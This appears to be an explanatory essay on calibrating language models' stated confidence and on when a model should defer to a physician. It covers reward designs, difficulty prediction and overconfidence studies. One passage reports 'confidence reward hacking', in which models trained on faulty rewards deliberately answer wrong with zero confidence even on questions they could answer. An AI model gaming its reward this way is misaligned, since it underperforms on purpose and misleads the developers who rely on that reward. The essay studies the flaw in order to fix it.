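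Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept this diagnosis but propose publishing a calibration score next to every accuracy score. They regard the two proposals as compatible. A penalty gives developers a stronger incentive because it changes which model ranks first. But it tests whether a model holds back when unsure only at the chosen threshold, whereas recorded confidence levels let each user apply their own, which may be stricter in a clinic than in a quiz.

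The theory's definition of a fact is also open to objection. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala developed in 2024, and states that this version contains no notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it could occur in the collection of documents from which the training text comes. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even a correct new diagnosis. The objection applies mainly to the earlier version, because the 2025 paper deals with errors more generally.

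Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests explains guessing better than it explains false certainty. Under ordinary scoring, a model could guess a birthday and add that it was 0.3% sure without losing points. Something else must explain why it sounds certain, such as a reward model that gives confident answers higher scores. Some leading models also still guess often on AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, so the existence of such a test isn't enough to stop guessing. That doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who want penalties in the tests that developers care about most.

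### A reward for honest confidence

If the trouble is that the reward ignores confidence, one can add confidence to the reward. Damani and colleagues do this in a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers and then states its confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and $y = 0$ for an incorrect one, it receives

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

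This is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score of that one answer. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when $q = p$ and negative otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected reward for any given answer by reporting $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Suppose the model gives papulopustular rosacea a 60% chance and erythematotelangiectatic rosacea 30%. Diagnosing the first and reporting 60% has an expected reward of 0.36. Diagnosing the second and reporting 30% has an expected reward of 0.09, and diagnosing the first but reporting 100% has one of 0.20.

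The two parts of the reward need careful balancing, because a model rewarded on the Brier score alone can get the best possible score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under five schemes. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under all of them.

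| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Honest attempt, 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| Correctness and log loss | −0.31 | 0.09 |

If the Brier penalty is doubled, a model earns more reward by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With log loss, that threshold is about 65%. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit, and at very low chances of success it always outweighs a fixed reward for correctness. Developers can avoid the problem by giving log loss a small weight and not allowing confidence close to 0 or 100%.

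Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward on several sets of questions and found that it did exploit these loopholes. With the Brier score or log loss alone as the reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on every set. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, a reward for correctness only gave 63% accuracy on easy questions and 21% on hard ones. RLCR's reward gave 63% and 20%, while using twice the Brier score gave 53% and 10%. Models trained with the faulty rewards sometimes wrote "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That might be acceptable if a human expert were available to take over, but the models also did this on questions they could have answered.

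The faulty rewards didn't always do harm. Doubling the Brier score made almost no difference on one set of maths problems, but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on a harder set. *UCPO*, another 2026 method, is meant to prevent such exploitation by handling definite and uncertain responses separately and adjusting the reward for uncertainty during training.

RLCR's reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Imagine entering each answer in many quizzes with different thresholds $t$. A stated confidence of $c$ means that the model answers in every quiz with a threshold below $c$ and abstains in the others. If $w(t)$ is the weight of the quiz with threshold $t$, a right answer earns $f(c)$ in total and a wrong one $g(c)$:

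$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Tan and colleagues prove that any such reward makes honesty optimal and gives the model no incentive to make deliberate mistakes. If the weight is $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, the formulas give $f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, which are the RLCR rewards for a right and a wrong answer. RLCR thus amounts to grading the model on all thresholds at once, with the most weight on the low ones.

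### Choosing the direction of the error

Many rewards make an honest confidence report optimal, but they penalize inaccurate reports differently. With RLCR, a model that has a 70% chance of being right loses 0.04 on average whether it reports 90% or 50%. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the reported confidence. With this reward, the same model loses 0.13 on average by reporting 90% and 0.05 by reporting 50%, so a model that can't judge its chances exactly should err on the low side.

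Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards from most to least tolerant of overconfidence and used them to train Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and a small Gemma 4 model. The models' confidence relative to their accuracy largely followed this order. Rewarding only correctness, at the most tolerant end, produced the most overconfident models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems, where many of its responses had the wrong format and so counted as errors.

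A hospital could use this to get a model that tends to underrate itself and so passes cases to a physician more often. However, training for caution can reduce accuracy. On the hard maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B answered 33% of the easiest group correctly when trained with the reward $c$ or $c + \ln(1-c)$, against 53% when rewarded only for correctness, although in theory the first reward gives no incentive to answer badly.

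### Accuracy against calibration

In Damani and colleagues' own tests, RLCR barely reduced accuracy. The table compares RLCR with training for correctness only, and with a second model trained to judge the first model's answers.

| Trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
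| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On maths, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with about the same accuracy, but the separate judge was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis barely helped on HotpotQA, where its ECE was still 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward.

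Ma and colleagues claim that a single reward for accuracy and calibration creates a conflict. Training for accuracy makes correct responses more likely. If correct responses also carry higher confidence, this raises the model's average confidence, which should fall if the model is overconfident. Damani and colleagues prove that the best possible model is both accurate and honest, but not that training will easily produce such a model, so their proof doesn't rule out this conflict.

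However, Ma and colleagues' derivation includes only the rise in confidence. The same training step also raises accuracy, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so accuracy and calibration need not conflict at every step. Their experiments are better evidence of a conflict. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, Qwen3-8B got 32.8% right after RLCR and 40.0% after training for correctness only.

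Their remedy, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and the answer, and the reward for calibration only to the words that state the confidence. The model attempts each question eight times, and the training target for its confidence in each attempt combines that attempt's result with the share of the eight answers that were right. The share is a steadier guide to the model's chances than a single result. Across five maths tests, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

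DCPO's confidence reward is flawed because it penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gets seven in ten attempts right but can't tell which, and the target is the average of that share and the result of the individual attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The target is then 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. The model minimises the average absolute difference by reporting 85% confidence, although it is right only 70% of the time.

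*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and confirmed only part of Ma and colleagues' result. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times with each method. On maths, accuracy was 70.6% with training on correctness only, 68.2% with RLCR and 72.2% with DCPO. ECE was 0.199 with correctness only, 0.159 with RLCR and 0.217 with DCPO. Separating the rewards, as DCPO does, therefore preserved accuracy on maths but didn't reproduce the gain in calibration, though it did improve calibration somewhat on code. Fan and colleagues were testing these methods as rivals to their own, so a further comparison by a neutral group would be useful.

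Fan and colleagues also noticed that models use only a few different confidence values, regardless of how they are trained. On code, half of DCPO's answers had its highest confidence value, so no cut-off could separate the better from the worse among them. Their own method, CREDO, calculates confidence from the relative probability of two reserved symbols instead of using a number the model writes. It gave 932 usable cut-offs on code, compared with 10 for DCPO and 12 for RLCR. Among the half of maths answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, compared with 95.2% of RLCR's. A clinic would need access to the model's probabilities to use CREDO.

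A single answer with a confidence score also leaves out the second most likely answer, which a physician may want to know. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that a model gives several answers, each with its own confidence. On a set of medical cases, one response with three diagnoses contained more correct ones than three separate RLCR responses did. But the diagnosis the extended model ranked first was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for RLCR.

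### Whether the gains carry over to new subjects

Kadavath and colleagues showed that a model trained to predict its own accuracy on trivia can misjudge its accuracy on other tasks. Training with calibration rewards carries over better, but not completely. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths and tested them on six sets of factual and reasoning questions. Fan and colleagues trained models on maths and tested them on code, and vice versa. The table combines these results with those of Damani and colleagues. All figures are ECEs for stated confidence.

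| Training subject and model | Correctness only, same subject | RLCR, same subject | Correctness only, new subjects | RLCR, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B (Damani) | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B (Damani) | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B (Lee) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B (Lee) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Maths, Llama-8B (Lee) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
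| Maths, Qwen3-8B (Fan) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Code, Qwen3-8B (Fan) | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

In every case, including on new subjects, models trained with RLCR were better calibrated than models trained only for correctness. Three groups found this with different models and questions, which is strong evidence that some of the benefit carries over to new subjects. But an ECE of 0.2 or more on a new subject is still large.

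DCPO carried over less reliably in Fan and colleagues' tests. A model trained with DCPO on code had an ECE of 0.21 on maths, against 0.34 with correctness-only training. When trained on maths, it had an ECE of 0.33 on code, slightly worse than the 0.32 with correctness-only training. Lee and Lee's own method adds a second confidence score, for the reasoning that led to the answer, and penalises high confidence in reasoning that ended in a mistake. It reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE on new subjects to 0.17 and left accuracy about the same as before training, at 51.6%.

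Training lowered models' confidence on new tasks more consistently than it improved their ranking of right answers above wrong ones. In Damani and colleagues' tests, RLCR training on HotpotQA raised the AUROC on other tasks from the base model's 0.54 to 0.68, but training on maths raised it only from 0.53 to 0.60. In Lee and Lee's tests, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.65 on the new subjects before any of this training and 0.66 after RLCR. Its ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.22, so the training had mainly lowered its stated confidence. A hospital with a set of graded cases could achieve much of that by using them to recalibrate the confidence of a model without this training. All these models have eight billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear how well such training carries over to new tasks in the much larger models that people consult in late 2026.

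## Estimating how well a human would do

Calibration training improves only a model's estimate of its own chances. The physician's chances depend on how hard the question is for people and on how good she is. Exam designers separate the two with item response theory. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each question has a difficulty $\beta$, each person has an ability $\theta$, and

$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

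Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 88% if their ability is two points above the difficulty and falls to 12% if it is two points below. A model's estimate of this chance can therefore be far off if it misjudges either the person's ability or the question's difficulty, even if it judges the other correctly.

### Predicting what people find hard

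Exam boards usually find out how hard a question is by trying it on real candidates, which can take months. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether 21 language models could predict difficulty from the text alone. They used 4,183 questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and two sections of the SAT. They gave each model the questions with their correct answers and asked it to estimate how hard students would find each one. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each model's difficulty ranking with the ranking from real candidates, who included more than 300 medical students for every medical question. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

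| | Medical | English reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

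The weakest models could hardly estimate which questions students find hard, and Llama 2 7B had an average correlation of only 0.04. Among the strong models, doing better on the exams did not reliably lead to better estimates. GPT-5 answered about 95% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 about 90%, yet GPT-4.1 estimated difficulty for students better. The medical exam is a partial exception, because GPT-5 had the highest correlation of any model there, though it was still low at 0.36.

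The models' predictions matched each other more closely than they matched the students' results, so pooling them helped only a little. Combining the best 14 models on SAT maths raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, and adding weaker ones lowered it again. On the medical exam, adding models made the predictions worse from the start. The predictions also fell in a narrow range near the easy end of the scale, so the advanced models overestimated the students. This error may matter more than the poor ranking when a model has to choose between its own answer and a person's, because it must compare their chances of being right.

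It is unclear whether a teacher would do better. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that experts' difficulty ratings also agree only weakly with candidates' results.

Li and colleagues told the models to predict difficulty as a weak, average or strong student would. Any single role was as likely to hurt the predictions as to help, but averaging the predictions from all the prompts raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and the overall average from 0.28 to 0.35. The researchers attribute this gain to random errors cancelling out, which seems right because the models could not imitate the assigned students when they took the exams themselves. Playing a weak student typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and GPT-5 still got 93.9% of the medical questions right, against 94.6% without the role. The prompts included little about what a weak student is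 like and no examples of real students' mistakes, so a fuller description might work better.

### What is hard for people and what is hard for models

A model with no data about people could assume that whatever it finds hard, a physician finds hard too. Li and colleagues' data show that this is a poor assumption. They fitted the Rasch model to the 21 language models' answers to estimate how difficult each question was for the models, then compared these difficulties with the students'. The correlation was 0.13 on the medical exam and no higher than 0.39 on the others. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70.4% were solved by more than nine in ten models.

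The correlation is low partly because most of the medical questions were easy for the models. At least 90% of the models solved each of about three-quarters of the questions, which leaves little variation in difficulty to compare with the students'. A model in a clinic has the same problem, because if nearly everything is easy for it, it can't use its own sense of difficulty to predict where a physician is likely to make a mistake.

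Li and colleagues also conclude that models are unaware of their own limits, because the predicted difficulties barely separated the questions a model got wrong from those it got right (the average AUROC was 0.56, and GPT-5's was 0.67). The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the models were predicting difficulty for students and the prompt included the correct answer. A model that predicted students' difficulties perfectly would still have an AUROC near 0.5 if its own mistakes were unrelated to what students found difficult.

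The exams contained almost no questions that were easy for students but hard for models. Most models failed at most 1.3% of the third of questions that students found easiest. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), presents 544 elementary tasks meant to be easy for people but hard for models. More than half involve a picture. One task is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

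The tasks come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single attempt, and each could solve every family when it had four tries. Kelly and colleagues also counted a family as passed only if the model got all four variants right every time. On this measure the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and one of the other models scored 18.6%.

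If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its mistakes were independent, it would get four variants right four times each in only $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of families. The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. This is useful because developers can measure a stable weakness and models can learn to allow for it. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), these included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

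The exam can't show how common such tasks are, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial task only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. It does show that models that can solve very difficult mathematical problems still fail some of these tasks. A model that predicted a physician's performance from its own would therefore overestimate her recall of a rare drug interaction that it recalls easily, and perhaps underestimate her ability to count the pustules in a photograph.

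### Why people misplace themselves

Even a person who reasons sensibly about other people's scores will often get their own rank wrong. Moore and Healy explain this by the quality of the information. Suppose that a quiz has 100 questions and that, before seeing it, one would guess a score of 50 for anybody. Taking the quiz gives fairly good information about one's own score, so one's estimate moves 80% of the way from 50 to the truth. It gives poorer information about other people, so the estimate of their scores moves only 40% of the way:

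$$\hat{x}_{\text{self}} = 50 + 0.8\,(x_{\text{self}} - 50), \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{other}} = 50 + 0.4\,(x_{\text{other}} - 50)$$

If everyone scores 90, each test-taker guesses 82 for themselves and 66 for the others. If everyone scores 10, the guesses are 18 and 34. The table gives the resulting errors. Overplacement is, as before, the expected lead minus the actual lead.

| Real scores, self and other | Estimates, self and other | Overestimation of own score | Overplacement |
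|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 90 | 82 and 66 | −8 | +16 |
| 10 and 10 | 18 and 34 | +8 | −16 |
| 70 and 90 | 66 and 66 | −4 | +20 |

On the easy quiz, people underestimate their own score but still believe they beat everyone else, while on the hard one they overestimate their score but believe they came last. Moore and Healy use this opposite pattern to reconcile experiments that had seemed to contradict each other. In the example, both errors arise without vanity or modesty, because people rely partly on a prior guess when the evidence is incomplete, as in the earlier explanation of the hard-easy effect.

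The last row most resembles consulting a specialist. The specialist scores 20 points higher, but the estimate of her score is pulled further toward 50, so the two people look equally good. Someone who reasons this way will undervalue an outstanding specialist even while slightly underestimating themselves.

### Whether this account fits a language model

The direction of these errors depends on knowing more about oneself than about others, and a language model probably does not. Its training text contains much about people, including exam statistics, studies of misdiagnosis and textbook warnings about common mistakes. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's information about itself is often poor.

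If a model's estimates moved 40% of the way to the truth for itself and 80% for people, the pattern would reverse. On the quiz where everyone scores 90, it would guess 66 for itself and 82 for the people, so it would defer to people who were no better. Where everyone scores 10, it would guess 34 for itself and 18 for them, so it would overrule people who were just as good. Moore and Healy's account still applies, but using it to predict which way a model will err requires measuring how good the model's information is about itself and about people.

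Li and colleagues' results suggest that models don't have very good information about people either. The models' predictions of difficulty bunched together, as estimates do when they stay close to a prior guess. The predictions also leaned towards the easy end, which suggests that the guess itself was too generous to students. A model with that bias would tend to rate itself too low compared with students, though this may not be true for specialists.

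The same errors could also have a less rational cause. Sun and colleagues point out that models learn from what people write and so may pick up human biases, including overconfidence. A model could then claim to be better than average at easy things because people write that way, whatever it knows about its own results. Showing a model the real scores of a group of people before it ranks itself could separate the two explanations. If poor information causes the misplacement, the real scores should remove much of it, but a habit copied from text might well persist.

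### Tests of placement

In the role-play experiment by Xu and colleagues, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered multiple-choice science questions as an expert in the subject, as a layman and as a randomly chosen person, and estimated their score in each role. Relative to its actual results, every model expected more of itself as an expert than without a role, and less as a layman. Llama and GPT-4o also expected too little as a random person, while Claude was about right. (Xu and colleagues subtract the model's own error from that of the role, so what they call overplacement towards experts would count here as the model placing itself too low.)

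The models' accuracy hardly changed with the role, which makes the result difficult to interpret. Suppose a model gets seven of ten questions right in every role and predicts seven for itself but four for the layman. By Xu and colleagues' measure, it has underrated the layman by three questions. But a real layman might well get four, in which case the model predicted correctly but failed to answer as a layman would. The experiment shows that a label such as "expert" changes how much success a model expects. Researchers would have to test real experts and laymen to find out whether it changes by the right amount.

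A debate avoids this difficulty because exactly one side wins, so well-calibrated estimates of the chance of winning should average 50% across both sides. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) paired ten models in 60 debates on policy questions. Each model privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches. The estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, before the models had seen any opposing argument, and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%.

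In a single debate, each side could have its own reasons for optimism, so Prasad and Nguyen slightly overstate the problem when they call such a pair of estimates logically impossible. But no private information can justify an average estimate of 83% over both sides of many debates, and by the end both models had read nearly the same transcript.

Information about the opponent changed the models' estimates of their chance of winning. When a model faced a copy of itself and the prompt described the opponent as equally capable, the average opening estimate was 64.1%. When the prompt also gave the chance of winning as exactly 50%, the average was 50%. Arguing raised these averages to 75.2% in the first case and 57.1% in the second. If arguing has the same effect in a medical consultation, a model should compare its diagnosis with the physician's before it defends its own.

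College debaters in an earlier study gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, so people begin a debate with a similar bias. But their estimates varied far more than the models' did, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8. Prasad and Nguyen take this to mean that people adjust their estimates to the situation, though it could equally reflect stable differences between people. All 240 of their debates were between language models, including those between copies of the same model, so the results don't directly measure how a model ranks itself against a person.

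Don Moore, of Moore and Healy, has since designed a study that measures overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in people and models on the same task. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, both groups guessed how other people had answered a survey, as on the game show *Family Feud*, and then estimated their own and others' performance. The platform collects forecasts of a study's results before their release. Forecasting for this study closed on 30 November 2026, and no results appear to be public yet. Scores from a shared task should measure overplacement much more cleanly than role-play can, although there are no obvious experts at guessing survey answers.

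### The average expert and a particular one

Even if a model could correctly estimate how often dermatologists are right about rosacea, it would know only their average accuracy. Suppose half the dermatologists in a clinic are right in 90% of such cases and the other half in 66%, for an average of 78%. A model that is right in 80% of cases would go by the average, overrule all of them and be right 80% of the time. If it knew which dermatologist it was dealing with, it could defer to the better half and overrule the rest, and the final diagnosis would be right 85% of the time.

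A physician's record is the obvious basis for estimating her accuracy, but a short record gives only a rough estimate. If she is right in 80% of cases, her score on a sample of 25 has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points takes 400 cases. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered 16 questions each, so the standard error is about 11 points for someone of average accuracy in that group.

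With a record of $n$ graded cases, a sensible estimate lies between the physician's own record and the average for her group:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + \frac{n}{n+m}\,(\text{record} - \text{average})$$

Here $m$ is the number of graded cases that the group average is worth as evidence, and it is larger when the physicians are much alike. If the average is 80% and $m = 20$, a physician who was right in 12 of 20 cases (60%) gets an estimate of 70%. If she was right in 48 of 80, also 60%, the estimate falls to 64%. The fraction $n/(n+m)$ plays the same role as the 40% and 80% in Moore and Healy's account. With no graded cases, the fraction is zero and the estimate is the group average. A chatbot in an ordinary conversation usually has no graded cases for the expert, although some systems do learn an expert's record from data.

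Even a long record can mislead if it covers the wrong cases. The Rasch model gives each person a single ability, so it predicts that a cardiologist and a dermatologist with the same overall score are equally likely to diagnose a rash correctly. Keeping a separate record for each kind of case avoids this mistake, but each record is much shorter. If 400 cases are spread evenly over 20 kinds of disease, each record has only 20 cases.

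A model needs a physician's track record to interpret her stated confidence. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) find that people differ reliably in how overconfident they are. The differences are stable over both short and long periods, and the tendencies to overestimate one's performance, to rank oneself too highly against others and to be too sure of one's beliefs share a common core. "I'm 90% sure" may therefore mean a 90% chance of being right from one physician and 70% from another, and the model can tell which only from their records. Because of this stability, a correction worked out from a physician's past cases should still be roughly right for her next ones.

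Without a person's graded record, a model may rely on whatever else it knows about them. In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues had their three models play people of different sexes, races and ages. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet gave lower estimates of their own performance when playing a woman than a man, and when playing someone under 25 or over 54 than someone in between, although the role made little difference to their accuracy. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly the same for every role. Playing a role isn't the same as judging a colleague, but a model that applied these associations in a consultation would rate a 60-year-old female doctor lower for reasons unrelated to her diagnoses. It would be safer to give the model her graded record than a description of her.

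The model also needs to know what the physician has seen. In the rosacea case, the model reads a description of a patient with a red face. The physician may have looked at the skin, found small pustules that the description leaves out, and asked how long the redness has lasted. Perhaps physicians who have only the description are right 60% of the time and those who have examined the patient are right 90% of the time. Even a model that knew the first figure exactly would then underestimate the accuracy of a physician who had examined the patient by 30 points. Scores on written exams can't correct this error, because every candidate works from the same text. In a conversation with the physician, the model can at least ask whether she has examined the patient and what she found.

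## The rule for choosing between two answers

Once a model has an estimate of its own chance of being right on a question, $m$, and of the physician's, $h$, it needs a way to compare them. Consulting her also costs time or money, $c$. To get the best result net of that cost, the model should defer when

$$h - c > m$$

The cost has to be in the same unit as the chances, so $c$ is the cost of one consultation divided by the cost of one wrong answer. If a wrong diagnosis does €2,000 of harm and a dermatologist's opinion costs €100, then $c$ is 0.05. If the model has a 78% chance of being right and the dermatologist has an 80% chance, the model should answer the case itself, because a consultation would improve the chance of a right answer by only two percentage points, and it takes five to justify the cost. If there is nobody to consult, the fixed threshold for abstaining replaces $h - c$.

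An error in the estimates lowers the expected score only if it changes the choice. The regret, which is the expected score lost compared with the best available choice, is then the absolute difference between $h - c$ and $m$. A model that overrates itself by ten points but estimates everything else correctly therefore loses at most ten points on a question, and often loses nothing.

### When the two answers differ

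In the rosacea case, the model already has the physician's answer. The cost of consulting her is spent and drops out of the comparison, but the disagreement is new information. If a question has only two possible answers and the two parties disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that it is the model is

$$\frac{m(1-h)}{m(1-h) + h(1-m)}$$

With $m = 0.9$ and $h = 0.8$, this chance is $0.18/0.26$, or 69%. The model should keep its answer, but with much less confidence than the 90% it had before it saw hers. If its real accuracy is only 75%, 15 points below its estimate, the chance is $0.15/0.35$, or 43%, and it should adopt her answer instead.

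The same formula is simpler as a ratio of odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{model right})}{\Pr(\text{expert right})} = \frac{m/(1-m)}{h/(1-h)}$$

Odds of 9 to 1 for the model against 4 to 1 for the physician give a ratio of 2.25, or a 69% chance that the model is right in the disagreement. Overconfidence near the top of the scale greatly distorts this estimate. If the model reports 99% when 90% would be accurate, its odds are multiplied by 11 and the estimate rises to 96%.

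Errors are often not independent, because a detail missing from a description can mislead both parties. The next table keeps $m$ at 90% and $h$ at 80% and varies how often both are wrong on a two-option question.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Model right when they disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 26% | 69% | 97% |
| 5% | 20% | 75% | 94% |
| 8% | 14% | 86% | 91% |

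Shared errors don't change which party to trust, because the chance that only the model is right is always $m - h$ higher than the chance that only the physician is right. But they make disagreements rarer and more one-sided, and they make agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues fits this pattern. The system and the physician were both wrong in 44 of 736 decisions, compared with about 27 if their errors had been independent. When exactly one of them was right, it was the system 78% of the time, while the formula gives 74% for their average accuracies.

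With more than two options, both parties can be wrong and still disagree. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and each party's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, the physician is right 40% of the time, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree the model is right 43% of the time, the physician is right 29% of the time, and both are wrong 29% of the time. The model's diagnosis is more likely to be right than the physician's but is still probably wrong, so a further test may be more useful than choosing between them.

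Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are in medicine. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), an AI system flagged 1,345 mammograms for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer, so there were four recalls without a diagnosed cancer for each cancer found. Recalling everyone the system flagged would have raised this to about 121, which makes sense only if missing a cancer is more than 121 times as bad as a needless recall.

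A clinic can also combine two opinions by a fixed rule instead of choosing between them. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated this for chest X-rays read by an AI system and one emergency physician. When an alarm from either was enough, they caught 90% of the abnormalities but correctly cleared 90% of the normal findings, compared with 97% for the AI alone. When both had to raise an alarm, they correctly cleared 99.5% of the normal findings but caught only 45% of the abnormalities.

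### Why overall scores are not enough

The rule requires $m$ and $h$ for the specific question, and overall scores can be a very poor substitute. Suppose a model and an expert answer the same 400 questions from two fields.

| | Field 1 (300 questions) | Field 2 (100 questions) | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 276 right (92%) | 40 right (40%) | 316 right (79%) |
| Expert | 225 right (75%) | 95 right (95%) | 320 right (80%) |
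| Better party in each field | 276 right | 95 right | 371 right (93%) |

The expert's overall score is slightly higher than the model's, so a model that applied the rule to overall scores would defer on every question, for a total of 320. A model that applied it to each field separately would total 371. If each consultation is penalized a twentieth as much as a wrong answer, the net scores are 300 for always deferring, 316 for never deferring and 366 for choosing by field.

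Overall scores are just as misleading when the model and the expert disagree. Based on those scores, the model would be right in 48% of the cases where only one of them is right. If errors are independent within each field, the true figure is 79% in the first field and 3% in the second.

The model doesn't have to recognise the field perfectly. If it places 80% of the questions in each field correctly, the expected total is still 350, and it needs to place only about 52% correctly to beat the expert alone. But even recognising every field correctly would give well below the 391 right answers it could get by choosing perfectly between the two answers on each question, assuming errors are independent within each field.

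In real cases, too, the expert can be better at some diagnoses and the model at others. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the late stage of liver scarring, and the AI model was better at diagnosing early scarring. A system that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

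### Learning to defer

In the example, somebody had already sorted the questions into fields. In learning to defer, software uses both parties' records to learn where each one is better.

The method grew out of rejection learning, which researchers have studied since the 1950s. There, a program may decline any case for a fixed penalty, so it answers whenever its chance of being wrong is smaller than the penalty. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the loss caused by the mistakes of whoever takes over. If $s$ is 1 when the program hands over a case and 0 when it keeps it, training minimises the total of

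$$(1-s)\,\text{loss}_{\text{model}} + s\,\text{loss}_{\text{expert}}$$

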